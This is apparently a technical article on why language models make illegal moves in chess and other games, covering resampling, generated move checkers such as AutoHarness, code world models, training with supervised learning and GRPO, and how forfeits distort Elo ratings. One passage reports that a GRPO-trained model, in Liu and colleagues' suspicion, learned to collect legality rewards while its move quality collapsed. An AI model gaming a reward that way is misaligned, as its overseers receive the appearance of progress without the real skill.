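A game engine or generated code can check each move the model proposes and send the game only the moves it accepts. A rejected move uses time and tokens but can't lead to a forfeit. A benchmark's retry rules, by contrast, apply only after the game has received an illegal move. In chess, python-chess can check moves if the agent has the full position. A strong engine could also reject legal blunders, but then the engine would be choosing many of the moves.

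### The cost of resampling

Let *a*(*m*) be the probability that the model proposes the move *m* in some position, and *p* the probability that its reply is illegal or unreadable. The agent plays a legal move *m* on the first call with probability *a*(*m*), on the second with probability *p* × *a*(*m*), and so on:

```
P(m is played) = a(m) × (1 + p + p² + …) = a(m) / (1 − p)
```

Resampling raises the probability of every legal move by the same factor, so it draws exactly from the model's distribution limited to legal moves. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this for any constraint that a program can check in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. In the earlier example with queen and knight moves, resampling chooses a queen move 14% of the time, which is the correct rate, while token-by-token masking chooses one 60% of the time.

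The expected number of calls is 1/(1 − *p*), or 1.25 if the model fails 20% of the time. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the same rule for language models in general. These are the costs implied by Liu and colleagues' results with the board in view and no legal-move list:

| Model | Replies without a legal move | Expected calls per move |
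|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.4% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 36.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 10 |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 95.5% | 22 |

As with retries, the model needs more calls than its average failure rate suggests, because some positions are harder than others. If a model never fails in half of all positions and fails 40% of the time in the other half, its average failure rate is 20%, but it needs an average of 1.33 calls per move instead of the 1.25 it would need if all positions were equally hard. If it always fails in some position, as it can when it always picks its most probable token, the loop never ends. An agent therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as showing the model the list of legal moves after the fifth rejection.

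Resampling repeats the reasoning as well as the move. This takes a lot of compute when a model writes thousands of tokens per turn, but the accepted move comes from the analysis written with it. Masking illegal moves only in the final answer can select a move that the analysis didn't lead to.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that wastes fewer attempts than plain resampling and still keeps the exact probabilities. The method records beginnings that can't lead to a valid output and subtracts their probability from later draws. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the illegal move `f1b5` and the rest to legal moves. Plain resampling takes two calls on average. If the method rules out `f1b5` after the first rejection, the second call must succeed, and the average falls to 1.5.

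In some of their tests, which involved generating test files for a database, a simpler method that ruled out only what had already failed still rejected more than 99% of outputs after 1,000 samples, while theirs rejected 70% to 95% after 100. But like masking, their method needs the token probabilities. It also helps most when a program draws many samples from one prompt, and a chess agent needs only one move per position.

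### What a warning changes

The result for resampling holds only if the prompt stays the same. Many agents instead add a message that the last move was illegal. Kim and colleagues treat a changed prompt as a different source of proposals. The agent then draws from the warned model's distribution limited to legal moves, which may favour other moves than the original one. If *g′*(*m*) is the probability of *m* under that second distribution, and the warning appears from the second call on, then:

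```
P(m is played) = a(m) + p × g′(m)
```

The warning can therefore affect at most a share *p* of the moves. In the queen and knight example, *p* is 58%. If 10% of the warned model's legal moves are queen moves, the agent plays a queen move about 12% of the time (6% + 58% × 10%) instead of 14%. The distortion is small here, and the warning saves calls if it makes legal replies more common.

Departing from the model's original distribution over moves isn't necessarily bad, since its preferences may have been poor. A good error message could make it reconsider the position. But *Feedback That Backfires in Games* found that keeping the failed move in the conversation usually made the small models it tested more likely to repeat that move.

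### AutoHarness

For a new game, someone has to write the checker. In *AutoHarness*, which they published in March 2026, Lou and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Flash do this, the model whose chess losses they attribute mostly to illegal moves. It writes two Python functions:

- `propose_action(board)` returns a move that should be legal.
- `is_legal_action(board, action)` returns true or false for any given move.

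Both functions receive only the text that the game shows the player. In a game with hidden information, such as Stratego, the checker therefore can't reveal anything the player isn't supposed to know.

The model improves the code through trial play. In each round, the generated code plays ten copies of a game in parallel for up to 1,000 steps, and a run stops if the code crashes or makes an illegal move. A component called the critic receives up to five failed steps and summarises the errors. The model then gets the old code, the failed positions and the error messages, and writes a new version. It must revise both functions if `is_legal_action` accepted a move that the game rejected, but only `propose_action` if `is_legal_action` had correctly called the move illegal.

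This method needs a game that reports illegal moves and allows thousands of trial moves without causing harm. TextArena does both. If an illegal action causes real damage, an agent would need a simulator to learn the rules this way.

### Choosing which version to improve

A new version can be worse than the one before it, so Lou and colleagues keep all versions in a tree and use Thompson sampling to decide which to revise next. For every version, the program draws a random number from a distribution that represents how promising the version is, and it picks the version with the highest draw. In the form that Hao Tang and colleagues introduced for repairing code in 2024, the distribution is:

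```
Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N)
```

Here *h* is the version's score between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of times the model has already revised that version, and *C* is the weight given to the score. In AutoHarness, the score is the share of moves that are legal, and *C* is 1.

Suppose version A makes 90% legal moves and version B makes 60%, and the model hasn't revised either one yet. Their draws average 0.63 and 0.53, so the program usually picks A but often tries B. If four revisions of A bring no improvement, A's average falls to 0.27 and the program becomes more likely to pick B. Any better revision would have joined the tree as a separate version. The search therefore spends most of its effort on good code without getting stuck on one approach.

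### Filter, verifier or complete player

Lou and colleagues describe three ways to use the finished code:

| Form | Role of the code | Role of the language model | Model calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Proposes a set of legal moves | Ranks them | One |
| Verifier | Accepts or rejects each proposal | Proposes moves | One or more |
| Policy | Chooses the move | None during play | None |

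The filter resembles a legal-move list, except that the generated set may be incomplete, and the model can't choose a move left out of it. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), co-author Carter Wendelken says the team has not explored this form much. Most of the published results are for the verifier, which adds a warning to the prompt after each rejection. Lou and colleagues call it a rejection sampler, but the warning can change the probabilities of the legal moves, so it doesn't sample exactly from the original model's distribution over them.

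### All legal in test play, not quite in real play

Lou and colleagues tested the approach on 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena, and removed any list of available moves from the prompts so the code couldn't copy it. Every move was legal in all 145 games, over 10,000 steps of test play per game. In the 32 games they chose for further tests, the search took 14.5 rounds on average, and 19 of these games took fewer than ten rounds.

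Many of the 145 games are variants of one another, and only about 55 are distinct. Pig, a simple dice game, has 13 versions. Standard chess took 64 rounds, the most of the 32 games, but a "long" version took 16 and a "blind" one 19. Breakthrough, which is played with pawn-like pieces, took two rounds in its standard form and 136 on a small board. The number of rounds evidently depends a good deal on luck, so the 64 rounds are weak evidence of how hard the rules of chess are to code.

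Test play without an illegal move doesn't prove that the code is correct. If errors were independent, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.03% per move after 10,000 steps with no failures, and that rate would affect roughly 1% of 40-move games. The test also used moves that the generated code proposed, and a language model may propose more unusual ones.

This difference seems to matter. When Flash chose the moves in 16 one-player games and the generated code checked them, seven games had a legal rate below 100%. These are some of the results:

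| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone | Legal moves, with verifier | Reward, Flash alone | Reward, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100.0% | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Lights Out | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.730 | 0.840 |

According to the abstract, the harness prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games. That is true of the test play but not of these runs, where the checker may have accepted some illegal moves of a kind the code itself had never proposed.

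### Did the verifier make Flash a better player?

Across all 16 one-player games, Flash with the verifier averaged a reward of 0.745, compared with 0.673 for Flash alone and 0.707 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peg Jump and Rush Hour account for two thirds of the improvement over Flash alone. Flash alone had its lowest rates of legal moves in these two games, so the verifier probably helped there. With 20 runs per game, smaller differences mean little. For example, the reward in Lights Out rose by 0.11 even though Flash alone had made no illegal moves in that game.

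In two-player games, Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. This overall lead probably isn't due to chance, since it comes from 640 matches across 16 games. Each game had only 40 matches, so the margin of error for a single game is about 15 percentage points. Flash with the verifier came out ahead in only nine games, so wide margins in some games must account for much of its lead. Against Flash alone, it won 64.8% of matches and came out ahead in 12 games.

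The choice of games probably favoured the verifier. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides by another co-author, lists 22 two-player games in which fewer than 99% of Flash's moves were legal. The share of legal moves was 84.0% in chess and 76.1% in Stratego. All 16 games in the match results are on this list. The verifier might have helped much less in games where Flash rarely makes illegal moves.

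Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no verifier. It may have lost many matches through its own illegal moves, but Lou and colleagues don't report how many. The results show that a small model with a verifier can beat a larger model without one. Testing whether the small model plays better when both move legally would have required giving both the same verifier.

### A player made only of code

For the one-player games, Lou and colleagues also had Flash write a complete player. The search now used the reward as well as legality, with *r* as the reward between 0 and 1:

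```
score = 0                if the code makes an illegal move
score = 0.5 + 0.5 × r    otherwise
```

The resulting programs made no illegal moves in any of the 16 games and averaged a reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting averaged 0.844, and Murphy reports 0.833 for Gemini 3 Flash. Running the programs costs almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning, cost about $640.

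GPT-5.2 scored higher than the programs in five games, lower in three and the same in eight. The programs' higher average comes from large leads in Peg Jump, Fifteen Puzzle and 2048. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times, against 20 for the programs, and it had no practice, while the search had up to 256 rounds of practice on each game. Code can be an excellent way to solve a fixed puzzle, but this result doesn't show that Flash is the better player.

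Lou and colleagues did not try this for two-player games, where a program has to anticipate an opponent. They also left out free-text games such as Codenames, so their results don't show whether generated code can check a clue or a promise.

### Wrongly rejected moves

A move checker that accepts an illegal move may cause the agent to forfeit, and one that rejects a legal move stops the agent from playing it, even when it is the best move available. Rejecting legal moves can't lower the share of played moves that are legal. For example, a chess checker that allowed only legal pawn moves would score 100% for as long as a pawn could move, but the agent would play terribly.

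Lou and colleagues don't report how often their checkers reject legal moves. Their training doesn't correct these errors either, because both of its revision rules apply only after an illegal move. If `is_legal_action` wrongly rejects a legal move, the game accepts the move and returns no error message.

Checkers are likely to misjudge castling and en passant. The chess prompt that Lou and colleagues reproduce shows only a drawn board, without castling or en passant rights. Unless the prompts for later turns include the earlier moves, no checker could always judge these moves correctly. The training would favour a checker that rejects every castling move over one that sometimes accepts illegal castling.

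Flash usually did better in matches when it used the move checkers, so they probably did not reject a large share of good moves. But a checker could occasionally reject a strong move and still improve the overall results by preventing many forfeits.

Lou and colleagues could easily have measured how often `is_legal_action` rejects valid moves. The original chess prompt in TextArena lists all valid moves. They removed that list, but they could have run the function on each move in it and counted the rejections.

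No independent team seems to have replicated AutoHarness. *Self-Harness* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies a related idea to programming and other computer tasks. An agent proposes small changes to its own harness and keeps each one only if tests show that earlier abilities still work. Success rates on held-out tasks rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. A similar test for a move checker could include legal moves that the checker must accept.

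### Writing the whole game as code

A checker predicts only whether a move is legal. A code world model is a program that simulates the whole game: the legal moves, the position after each move, what each player sees, and the final result. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs from a game's rules and records of five games played with random moves.

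Each step of the recorded games becomes a test. The simulator has to reproduce the new position, which moves are legal and the rewards, and the model revises the code until the code passes every test or the model has made 500 attempts. During play, a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search chooses the moves without the language model. It simulates 1,000 continuations before each move and favours the moves that tend to lead to wins. It can choose only from moves that the simulator lists as legal.

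For five games without hidden information, the simulators passed all of their tests after two to 17 model calls on average. One of the five, generalised chess, has new rules that Lehrach and colleagues made up. The code agent then played 200 games of each against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly and had no list of the legal ones:

| Game | Won by the code agent | Of these, by Gemini's forfeit |
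|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 |

A forfeit here means that a player tried an illegal move or its program failed. Gemini forfeited every backgammon game, so those results don't measure strategy. In Connect Four, Gemini almost always moved legally and still lost, so the search-based player must have been stronger. Most of that strength comes from the search algorithm, whereas a verifier leaves the choice of move to the language model.

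The simulators were less reliable in games with hidden information, where another generated function has to infer what the player can't see. Gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, was the worst case. After 500 attempts, the simulator still failed about a fifth of its tests. The code agent still beat Gemini, because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. Against an opponent that searched with the true rules, the code agent forfeited 94%. It rarely forfeited against Gemini, presumably because Gemini failed before the games reached the stages that the simulator got wrong.

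Even a high test score doesn't rule out forfeits. In Hand of War, another invented card game, the simulator correctly predicted 98% of new transitions, but the code agent forfeited 50 of its 200 games against Gemini. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* states in its abstract that the method avoids illegal moves only if the simulator is correct.

Lou and colleagues think writing a full simulator is more work than many games require. A move checker doesn't need to track how the position changes or who wins, and the agent can still use what the language model knows about strategy. But an agent that searches ahead needs a simulator of the whole game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to produce such simulators with fewer resources by training small models to write them, and likewise predicts strong play only if the code gets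 the rules right.

### Rare rules that the tests miss

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with OpenAI models on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In Connect Four, search with a generated simulator won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly, which supports the earlier result for simple games.

He then designed a game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule could pass every test on random games, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in the search. Against an opponent with the true rules, the agent using this simulator scored 40.4%, while an agent using the true rules scored 49.5%.

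The expected harm depends on how likely the tests are to miss the rule:

```
expected harm = cost in play × (1 − share of random games that trigger the rule)^N
```

*N* is the number of random games in the test. The loss in play from missing the rule was 9.1 percentage points. With five test games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, the tests would miss the rule 88% of the time, for an expected loss of 8 points. With 100 games, they would miss it 8% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.7 points. Aguilar Martín chose the rule to produce this effect, so the size of the loss isn't typical. When the written rules left out the tiebreak, more examples didn't help, because the models he tested never worked it out from recorded games.

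The missing rule was about who wins, but a checker for legal moves could have the same weakness. Its training relies on moves from its own code, and those moves may rarely reach positions where an unusual rule applies. In another small game, Aguilar Martín replaced one of 2,000 random test games with a game by a trusted strong player, and the test then exposed a faulty function that it had previously passed. Positions from master games would serve the same purpose for a chess move checker.

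## Does training remove illegal moves?

Training makes a model propose fewer illegal moves, whereas masks and checkers only stop those moves from reaching the game. In one experiment, training raised the share of positions in which a small model gave a legal chess move from 10% to 88%. Networks built only for chess move legally in almost every ordinary position. However, errors return in positions unlike those in the training data, and a model that has learned to submit legal moves can still reason about impossible ones.

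### Two ways to learn the rules

One way is imitation. The model reads positions from recorded games and learns to predict the move that came next. Nobody tells it the rules, but every recorded move is legal, so any probability it gives to illegal moves is wasted. If *m* is the recorded move and *e* is the total probability of all illegal moves in that position, the quantity that training reduces splits into two parts:

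```
−log p(m) = −log(1 − e) − log p(m | the move is legal)
```

The first part depends only on legality and is smallest when *e* is zero. It shrinks from 0.69 to 0.01 as *e* falls from 50% to 1%, so at 1% training gains little from removing the remaining errors. It also applies only to positions that occur in the data.

The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes its own moves and illegal ones receive a penalty or a smaller reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model answers the same prompt several times and a program scores each answer. Training then makes answers scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

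GRPO needs some legal moves to start from, because the model learns nothing from a group of equally bad answers. Without a list of legal moves, the untrained Qwen3-8B makes a legal move 9.8% of the time, so a group of eight independent answers would contain no legal move about 44% of the time. Training by imitation first makes such groups rare.

### Qwen3-8B before and after

Liu and colleagues used both methods on Qwen3-8B. They began with two stages of supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. The first stage had about 12,300 examples of chess conversation and board exercises, such as converting a game record to FEN. The second had about 21,300 position analyses by four larger models, each ending in one of Stockfish's top three moves, and the 652 self-corrections collected from their games.

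GRPO followed, with 56,000 positions from Lichess and eight answers to each. Stockfish had found the top moves in advance, and every answer earned a reward made up of three parts:

```
reward = 0.1 × (correct format) + 0.3 × (legal move) + 0.6 × (top move)
```

An illegal move in the correct format receives a reward of 0.1, a weaker legal move 0.4, and a top move 1.0. No reward is negative, but GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so 0.1 acts as a penalty whenever the other answers receive more.

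The first four rows below come from the same 1,000 test positions as before, with one attempt at each:

| Measure | Before training | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, no list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Top-three moves, no list | 2.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% |
| Legal moves, with list | 96.2% | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Top-three moves, with list | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Rating, with list | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |

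Supervised training produced most of the gain in legal moves, and GRPO produced most of the gain in good moves when the model had the list. The first increase in rating is larger than its margin of error, but the second isn't, partly because the final model played only 16 games with the list. The same training also raised Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct's share of legal moves without the list from 4.5% to 85.1%.

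With the list, GRPO made illegal replies slightly more common. The reward formula can explain this. Assuming every reply was in the correct format, the average reward still rose from 0.53 to 0.62, because the model gained more reward from playing additional top moves than it lost from playing additional illegal ones.

In full games without the list, 30.7% of the trained model's attempts were illegal, compared with at most 12.4% in the test positions, and its rating of 1472 was below the random player's 1524. Retries may explain the difference in illegal attempts, since every failed attempt on a turn is counted in full games. If the model's first attempt fails 12.4% of the time, about three quarters of its retries would have to fail to bring the rate to 30.7%. The model may also have reached more difficult positions in its own games.

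### Legal moves without the rules

GRPO seems to have improved the model's choice of legal moves more than its ability to identify them. When Liu and colleagues asked it to list the legal moves of a given piece, 51.9% of the moves it listed were legal after supervised training and 52.6% after GRPO. But when it played without the list, the share of its moves that were legal rose by 21 points. The model may have learned to prefer moves that it usually gets right, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

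The reward also depends only on the final move, not the reasoning. Liu and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the trained model as an example of careful double-checking. In the position, White's queen can take a rook on f6. The analysis has Black's knight on g6 recapturing on f6, which is an illegal move, and misses that Black's queen on d8 can recapture. It also mentions a pawn on g7 that isn't there. The model then takes the rook, a legal move that loses a queen for a rook, and describes this as a winning combination.

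### Can a penalty make play too safe?

A reward for legality could encourage a model to avoid complicated moves. Suppose it can choose between a quiet move that is always legal and is a top move 10% of the time, and a complicated capture that is legal 70% of the time and a top move 30% of the time. Under the formula above, the quiet move earns 0.46 on average and the capture 0.49. If the weights for legality and top moves were swapped, the quiet move would earn 0.73 and the capture 0.61, and training would favour the quiet move.

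The size of the penalty matters in the same way when the reward covers a whole game. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents with reinforcement learning, gives 10 points for a win and subtracts 10 for a loss and 0.5 for invalid actions. With these values, risking an invalid action increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of winning instead of losing by more than 2.5 percentage points. With a penalty of 5, it would have to raise that chance by more than 25 percentage points.

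Such penalties may make language models play too safely, but this is still a conjecture. The closest evidence is another experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the reward for a legal move ranged from 0 for the worst to almost 1 for the best, based on its rank among all legal moves, with 0.1 extra for the format. After training on 10,000 positions, the model gave a legal move 84.0% of the time without the list of legal moves, up from 66.3%. But with the list, its moves were 9.8% worse than the average legal move, counting an illegal move as a winning chance of zero. Nearly all of that shortfall came from the 9.7% of replies without a legal move, so the model's legal moves were about as good as random ones. Before this training, its legal moves had been about 19% better than average.

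The model played legal moves more often, but the quality of its play collapsed. Liu and colleagues suspect that it learned to collect rewards without looking for the best moves. The result doesn't show that the model had become cautious, because the reward still favoured better moves.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top moves, with no reward for legality, training soon broke down, probably because too few answers earned any reward. Rewards for format and legality gave the model something to learn from while good moves were still rare.

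### ChessLLM

Imitation alone can also train a general language model to play legal moves nearly always. In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ChessLLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, to give Stockfish's best move for a position written in FEN. After 0.5 billion tokens of training, its moves were legal in 99.11% of 10,000 new positions similar to those in the training data.

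In games against Stockfish, they report only that more than 90% of its moves were legal on the first attempt. If errors were independent, a model whose moves are 99.11% legal would complete about 70% of 40-move games without an illegal move, while a model at 90% would complete between 1% and 2%.

ChessLLM's published Elo rating of 1788 therefore depends on a rule that allowed it up to ten attempts per move. The rating also looks too high. It comes from a match against a version of Stockfish rated 1570 to 1720, which ChessLLM lost with 30 wins, one draw and 69 defeats. By the usual Elo formula, that result corresponds to a rating of about 1430 to 1580.

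Adding positions from long games and endgames to ChessLLM's training data increased the share of its moves that were legal on the first attempt. Zhang, Han and colleagues credit the added data with a gain of 350 Elo points. Many of the model's earlier errors may therefore have come from positions that were rare in its training data.

### Rare positions are the real test

Specialised chess models show this more clearly. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games. It started from GPT-2, an early language model, but each of its tokens is a complete move, so it can't produce an unreadable one. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on about 525 million positions with Stockfish's best moves. They removed positions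 in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, and used such positions for testing. Neither test restricted the model to legal moves:

| Model | Test positions | Chosen move was legal |
|---|---|---|
| Allie | Human games | 100.0% |
| Allie | Human games, king in check | 100.0% |
| Allie | Random games | 99.9% |
| Allie | Random games, king in check | 96.6% |
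| Mészáros and colleagues | Ordinary positions | 100% |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Up to 15 white knights and four rooks | 90.2% |

A player in check must capture the attacking piece, block the attack or move the king to safety. Checks in human games often follow familiar patterns, so a model can do well by learning the usual replies. In random games, the check may come from a piece on an odd square, and the usual reply may be illegal. A model must apply the rule to the actual position to succeed there, so the 96.6% is better evidence of Allie's grasp of the rules than the 100%.

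An average over all positions can hide this weakness. If the king were in check in only 3% of the random positions, an error rate of 3.4% in those positions would alone produce the overall 0.1% error rate for random games.

As with AutoHarness's test play, even a perfect score leaves room for errors. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained scored perfectly on 1,000 ordinary positions, but its error rate could still be about 0.3%, enough to affect 11% of 40-move games. Allie's score covers only its most probable move. Allie gives illegal moves a total probability of 0.2%, so a program that sampled from all of its moves would play at least one illegal move in about 8% of 40-move games.

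Still, these models have learned more than a collection of familiar positions. In the network of Mészáros and colleagues, the rules carried over to boards full of knights much better than strategy did. The network moved legally nine times out of ten on those boards, but only 2% of its moves there matched Stockfish's first choice.

A specialised model can also play legally without having learned the rules. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind chess network that reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans. Ordinary code generates the legal moves, the network estimates the winning chances after each one, and the program plays the best. Because the program considers only legal moves, its perfect legality isn't evidence that the network has learned the rules. Mészáros and colleagues used nearly the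 same data and a network of the same size, but let it choose from all 1,968 possible moves, legal or not.

### Does legality carry over to other games?

The best evidence comes from variants of chess, such as Chess960, in which the pieces on the first rank start in a shuffled order. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network only on standard chess, but 96.5% of its first moves from these positions were legal. This is modest transfer, because the pieces move the same way and only the castling rule changes.

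The gains from training can depend on how the prompt presents the board. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, with separate experiments for legal moves and best moves. Supervised training had failed because the models only repeated the prompt. GRPO worked much better, but the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt contained a drawn board instead of a description in words. A model that depends so much on the format is unlikely to apply what it learned to a new game.

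Liu and colleagues did not test their chess-trained models on other games. Training on chess could even cause errors in a related game. In xiangqi, for instance, the horse moves much like a knight, but a piece next to it can block its path, so a model that moved it exactly like a knight would sometimes make an illegal move.

Training on many games through self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, might teach a more general habit of checking the rules. Few papers report rates of illegal moves before and after such training. Liu and colleagues say they lacked the resources for self-play, and Zhang, Han and colleagues leave it to future work.

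### What happens to other abilities?

Liu and colleagues did test Qwen3-8B on tasks other than games:

| Test | Before training | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9 | 30.4 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.6 | 15.4 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 25.2 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (writing code) | 41.3 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| CruxEval (understanding code) | 73.3 | 68.0 | 72.3 |
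| DROP (reading comprehension) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

Supervised training lowered three of the six scores, and GRPO recovered much of the loss. The final model was slightly worse than the original on three tests and much better at logic puzzles.

That improvement probably has little to do with the rules of chess. When Liu and colleagues followed the supervised chess training with reinforcement learning on mathematics instead, the model scored 42.4 on the puzzles, compared with 28.0 after the same kind of mathematics training without the chess examples. The chess examples contain step-by-step analyses by larger models, and Liu and colleagues observed that the trained model solved puzzles more systematically and checked its answers. They ran all these tests with the model's separate reasoning mode off, so the effect on that mode is unknown.

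## How well do models play once their moves are legal?

A model can follow every rule of chess and still play badly. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, includes two models that each make legal moves 99.7% of the time but have ratings 1,106 points apart. Illegal moves still decide many games for weaker models, but a model may already be losing when it forfeits, so preventing illegal moves may improve results less than the number of forfeits suggests.

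### Separating legality from skill

Let *f* be the share of games that a model forfeits, and *s* its average score in the games it completes, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If the opponent never forfeits, then:

```
expected score = (1 − f) × s
```

A model with a 1% chance of an illegal move and no retries forfeits about 33% of its 40-move games. If it plays the rest as well as its opponent (*s* = 0.5), it scores 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.335. The Elo scale turns a score *E* into a rating difference:

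```
difference = 400 × log10( E / (1 − E) )
```

A score of 0.335 gives −119, so the model looks about 120 points weaker than an opponent of equal skill.

Some remedies for illegal moves may also make legal moves worse. For example, GPT-4.1 solved fewer puzzles when given a list of legal moves, and token-by-token masking can favour the wrong piece. A remedy that ends all forfeits but lowers *s* to 0.4 leaves the model 70 points below its opponent, which is still a gain of about 50 points. The gain disappears if *s* falls to 0.335.

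The same forfeit rate lowers a stronger player's Elo rating more. Forfeiting one game in ten lowers a model's rating by 35 points if it is as good as its opponents, and by 130 points if it scores 90% in completed games. Even if it won every completed game, it would score only 90% overall.

If opponents also forfeit a share *g* of games, the expected score becomes *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*) × *s*. This version applies to the AutoHarness matches, because Gemini 2.5 Pro played without a verifier and could lose by making illegal moves.

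The full games in Liu and colleagues' study allow a rough check of the simple formula. For the four models that played both with and without the legal-move list, the formula uses the forfeit rates to predict an average gain of 105 rating points from the list, with *s* fixed at 0.5. The measured average was 106. The agreement is partly luck, since the prediction for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 59 points too low and the formula ignores the many forfeits by opponents that also lacked the list.

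*LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the public results page of Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, plots legality and skill separately. The horizontal axis shows Game Duration, and the vertical axis shows the win rate excluding losses caused by failing to follow instructions. A model in the top left corner plays well but often fails to finish its games.

### Were the forfeited games already lost?

The formula assumes that models would have done as well in the forfeited games as in the completed ones. That is doubtful, because illegal moves in Game Arena come mostly from weaker models late in the game, when their positions are getting worse, and forfeiting a hopeless game barely lowers a model's score.

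Let *s_f* be the score the model would have achieved in its forfeited games if it had been able to play on. Then:

```
score without forfeits = (1 − f) × s + f × s_f
```

For the model that forfeits 33% of its games and scores 0.5 in the others, the gain depends heavily on *s_f*:

| Score in the forfeited games, if played on | Overall score | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 119 |
| 0.3 | 0.434 | 73 |
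| 0.1 | 0.368 | 25 |
| 0 | 0.335 | 0 |

Smaller side effects can also outweigh the benefit. If *s_f* is 0.1, a remedy does more harm than good once it lowers the score in the other games below about 0.45.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every model. Kimi K2 forfeited its four games against o3 within eight moves, probably before it could reach a lost position. For a model like that, *s_f* could be close to *s*.

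Engine evaluations of the positions in which models forfeited would settle the question. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the records of their games, including each state, action and model output. But their Stockfish analysis averages the winning chances over many games, and they don't report the number of forfeits or the evaluations of the positions where they occurred.

Anyone could calculate these from the released records. The first step is to find the games that ended after four failed attempts. Stockfish then evaluates the last position in each, and the average winning chance is an estimate of *s_f*. This estimate may be too high or too low, because a weak model can easily lose a position that Stockfish rates as won. A better estimate would use the actual results of completed games in which the same model had a similar evaluation at a similar stage.

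The only indirect evidence comes from the games in which Kolasani and colleagues combined a reasoning model with versions of GPT-4.1 and so removed all instruction-following errors. If the combination played as well as the reasoning model alone, its score reveals what the forfeited games were worth:

| Reasoning model | Share forfeited, alone | Score in completed games | Score of the combination | Implied score in forfeited games |
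|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 77% | 62.9% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 76% | 78.9% | 85% |

DeepSeek R1's result fits the objection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's doesn't. Neither result is strong evidence, because GPT-4.1 may have changed the moves. Kolasani and colleagues also give two scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, 53.0% (used here) and 41.9%. The models' opponent was the random player, which never checkmated a reasoning model, so few of these forfeits can have happened in lost positions.

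Researchers can avoid the problem by testing single positions, where a model that gives an illegal answer misses one question instead of losing a game. Epoch AI's test of this kind, which asks for the single best move, is hard even for good players. Most of the people who tried a sample of the puzzles had US Chess Federation ratings between 1700 and 2400, and the top two answered 75% correctly.

### Legal but aimless

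In LLM Chess, models can ask for the legal moves, but some still play poorly. Qwen2.5-Max played 60 games against a random player without losing any through an instruction-following error, but it didn't win any. It drew 58 by reaching the 100-move limit and was checkmated in the other two. Its score of 48.3% is about what a second random player would get.

GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. The published percentages imply that, in 80 games, it won one by checkmate, lost ten by checkmate and drew 68, with one ending in an instruction-following error. GPT-4.1 Mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and played Stockfish's best move on only 4.1%.

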